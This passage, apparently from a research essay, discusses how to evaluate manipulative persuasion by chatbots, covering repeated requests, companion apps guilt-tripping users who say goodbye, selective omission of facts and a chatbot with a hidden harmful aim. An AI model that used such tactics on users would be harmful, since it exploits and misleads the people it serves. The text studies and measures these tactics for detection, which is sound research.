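Exceptions include Freedman and Fraser's study, which left two weeks between requests, and the Chinese loan study, which involved real debts and followed borrowers for a year. But the AI tests have mostly kept the short encounters and low stakes of the older experiments. The DeepMind study required only five exchanges with the model, and participants in the Jessie study had used Jessie for 15 minutes.

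Repetition could make a weak tactic matter more. Suppose a chatbot asks for something once a day, and each request has a 5% chance of success regardless of what happened before. After 60 days, about 95% of users would have said yes at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But people who have refused ten times are likely to refuse again, and some will delete the app. The true figure would therefore be lower, but an experiment with one request can't measure by how much.

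Long use could also weaken a tactic, if people learn to recognise it. The published averages don't show which effect is larger, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the result of a single conversation as an upper or lower limit on a tactic's effect over long use.

Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in the UK or the US and found a significant difference in 22 of 24 tests. A tactic's average effect on American students may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on chatbot users elsewhere.

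### Which gaps need labels and which need experiments

An evaluator could close some of these gaps by adding a label and a simple rule. For low-ball, she would compare the price before and after the user agreed. For the companion apps' tactics, she would read the apps' replies to every goodbye. The two people who coded those replies for De Freitas and colleagues agreed closely, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for all six apps. They agreed much more than language models do on long lists of persuasion strategies, probably because they knew exactly where to look and had only six tactics to choose from.

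To detect selective information, the evaluator could list the facts a fair answer should include before the test, such as the risk of losing money on an investment, and afterwards check which ones the model left out. This would take more preparation and time than labelling tactics, but it would cover a kind of influence that current lists of cues mostly miss.

Labels may also help users directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that names a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, using a list of 17 that includes flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. The 488 participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, and those who saw the interface moved 78% less towards that aim than those who didn't. But the interface also warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and pointed out the chatbot's hidden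 incentives, so naming the tactics may have contributed little to this reduction.

Researchers can't learn from new labels how people respond to these tactics over months of use or when the stakes are high. They also can't ethically guilt-trip people for a year, but a company whose app already uses guilt trips could turn them off for a random half of its users and follow both groups for several months to see whether the tactics keep working once people are used to them.

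The company could also test whether the tactics drive people away. In their final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. The company has a commercial reason to find out whether users actually leave, and so to run the experiment.
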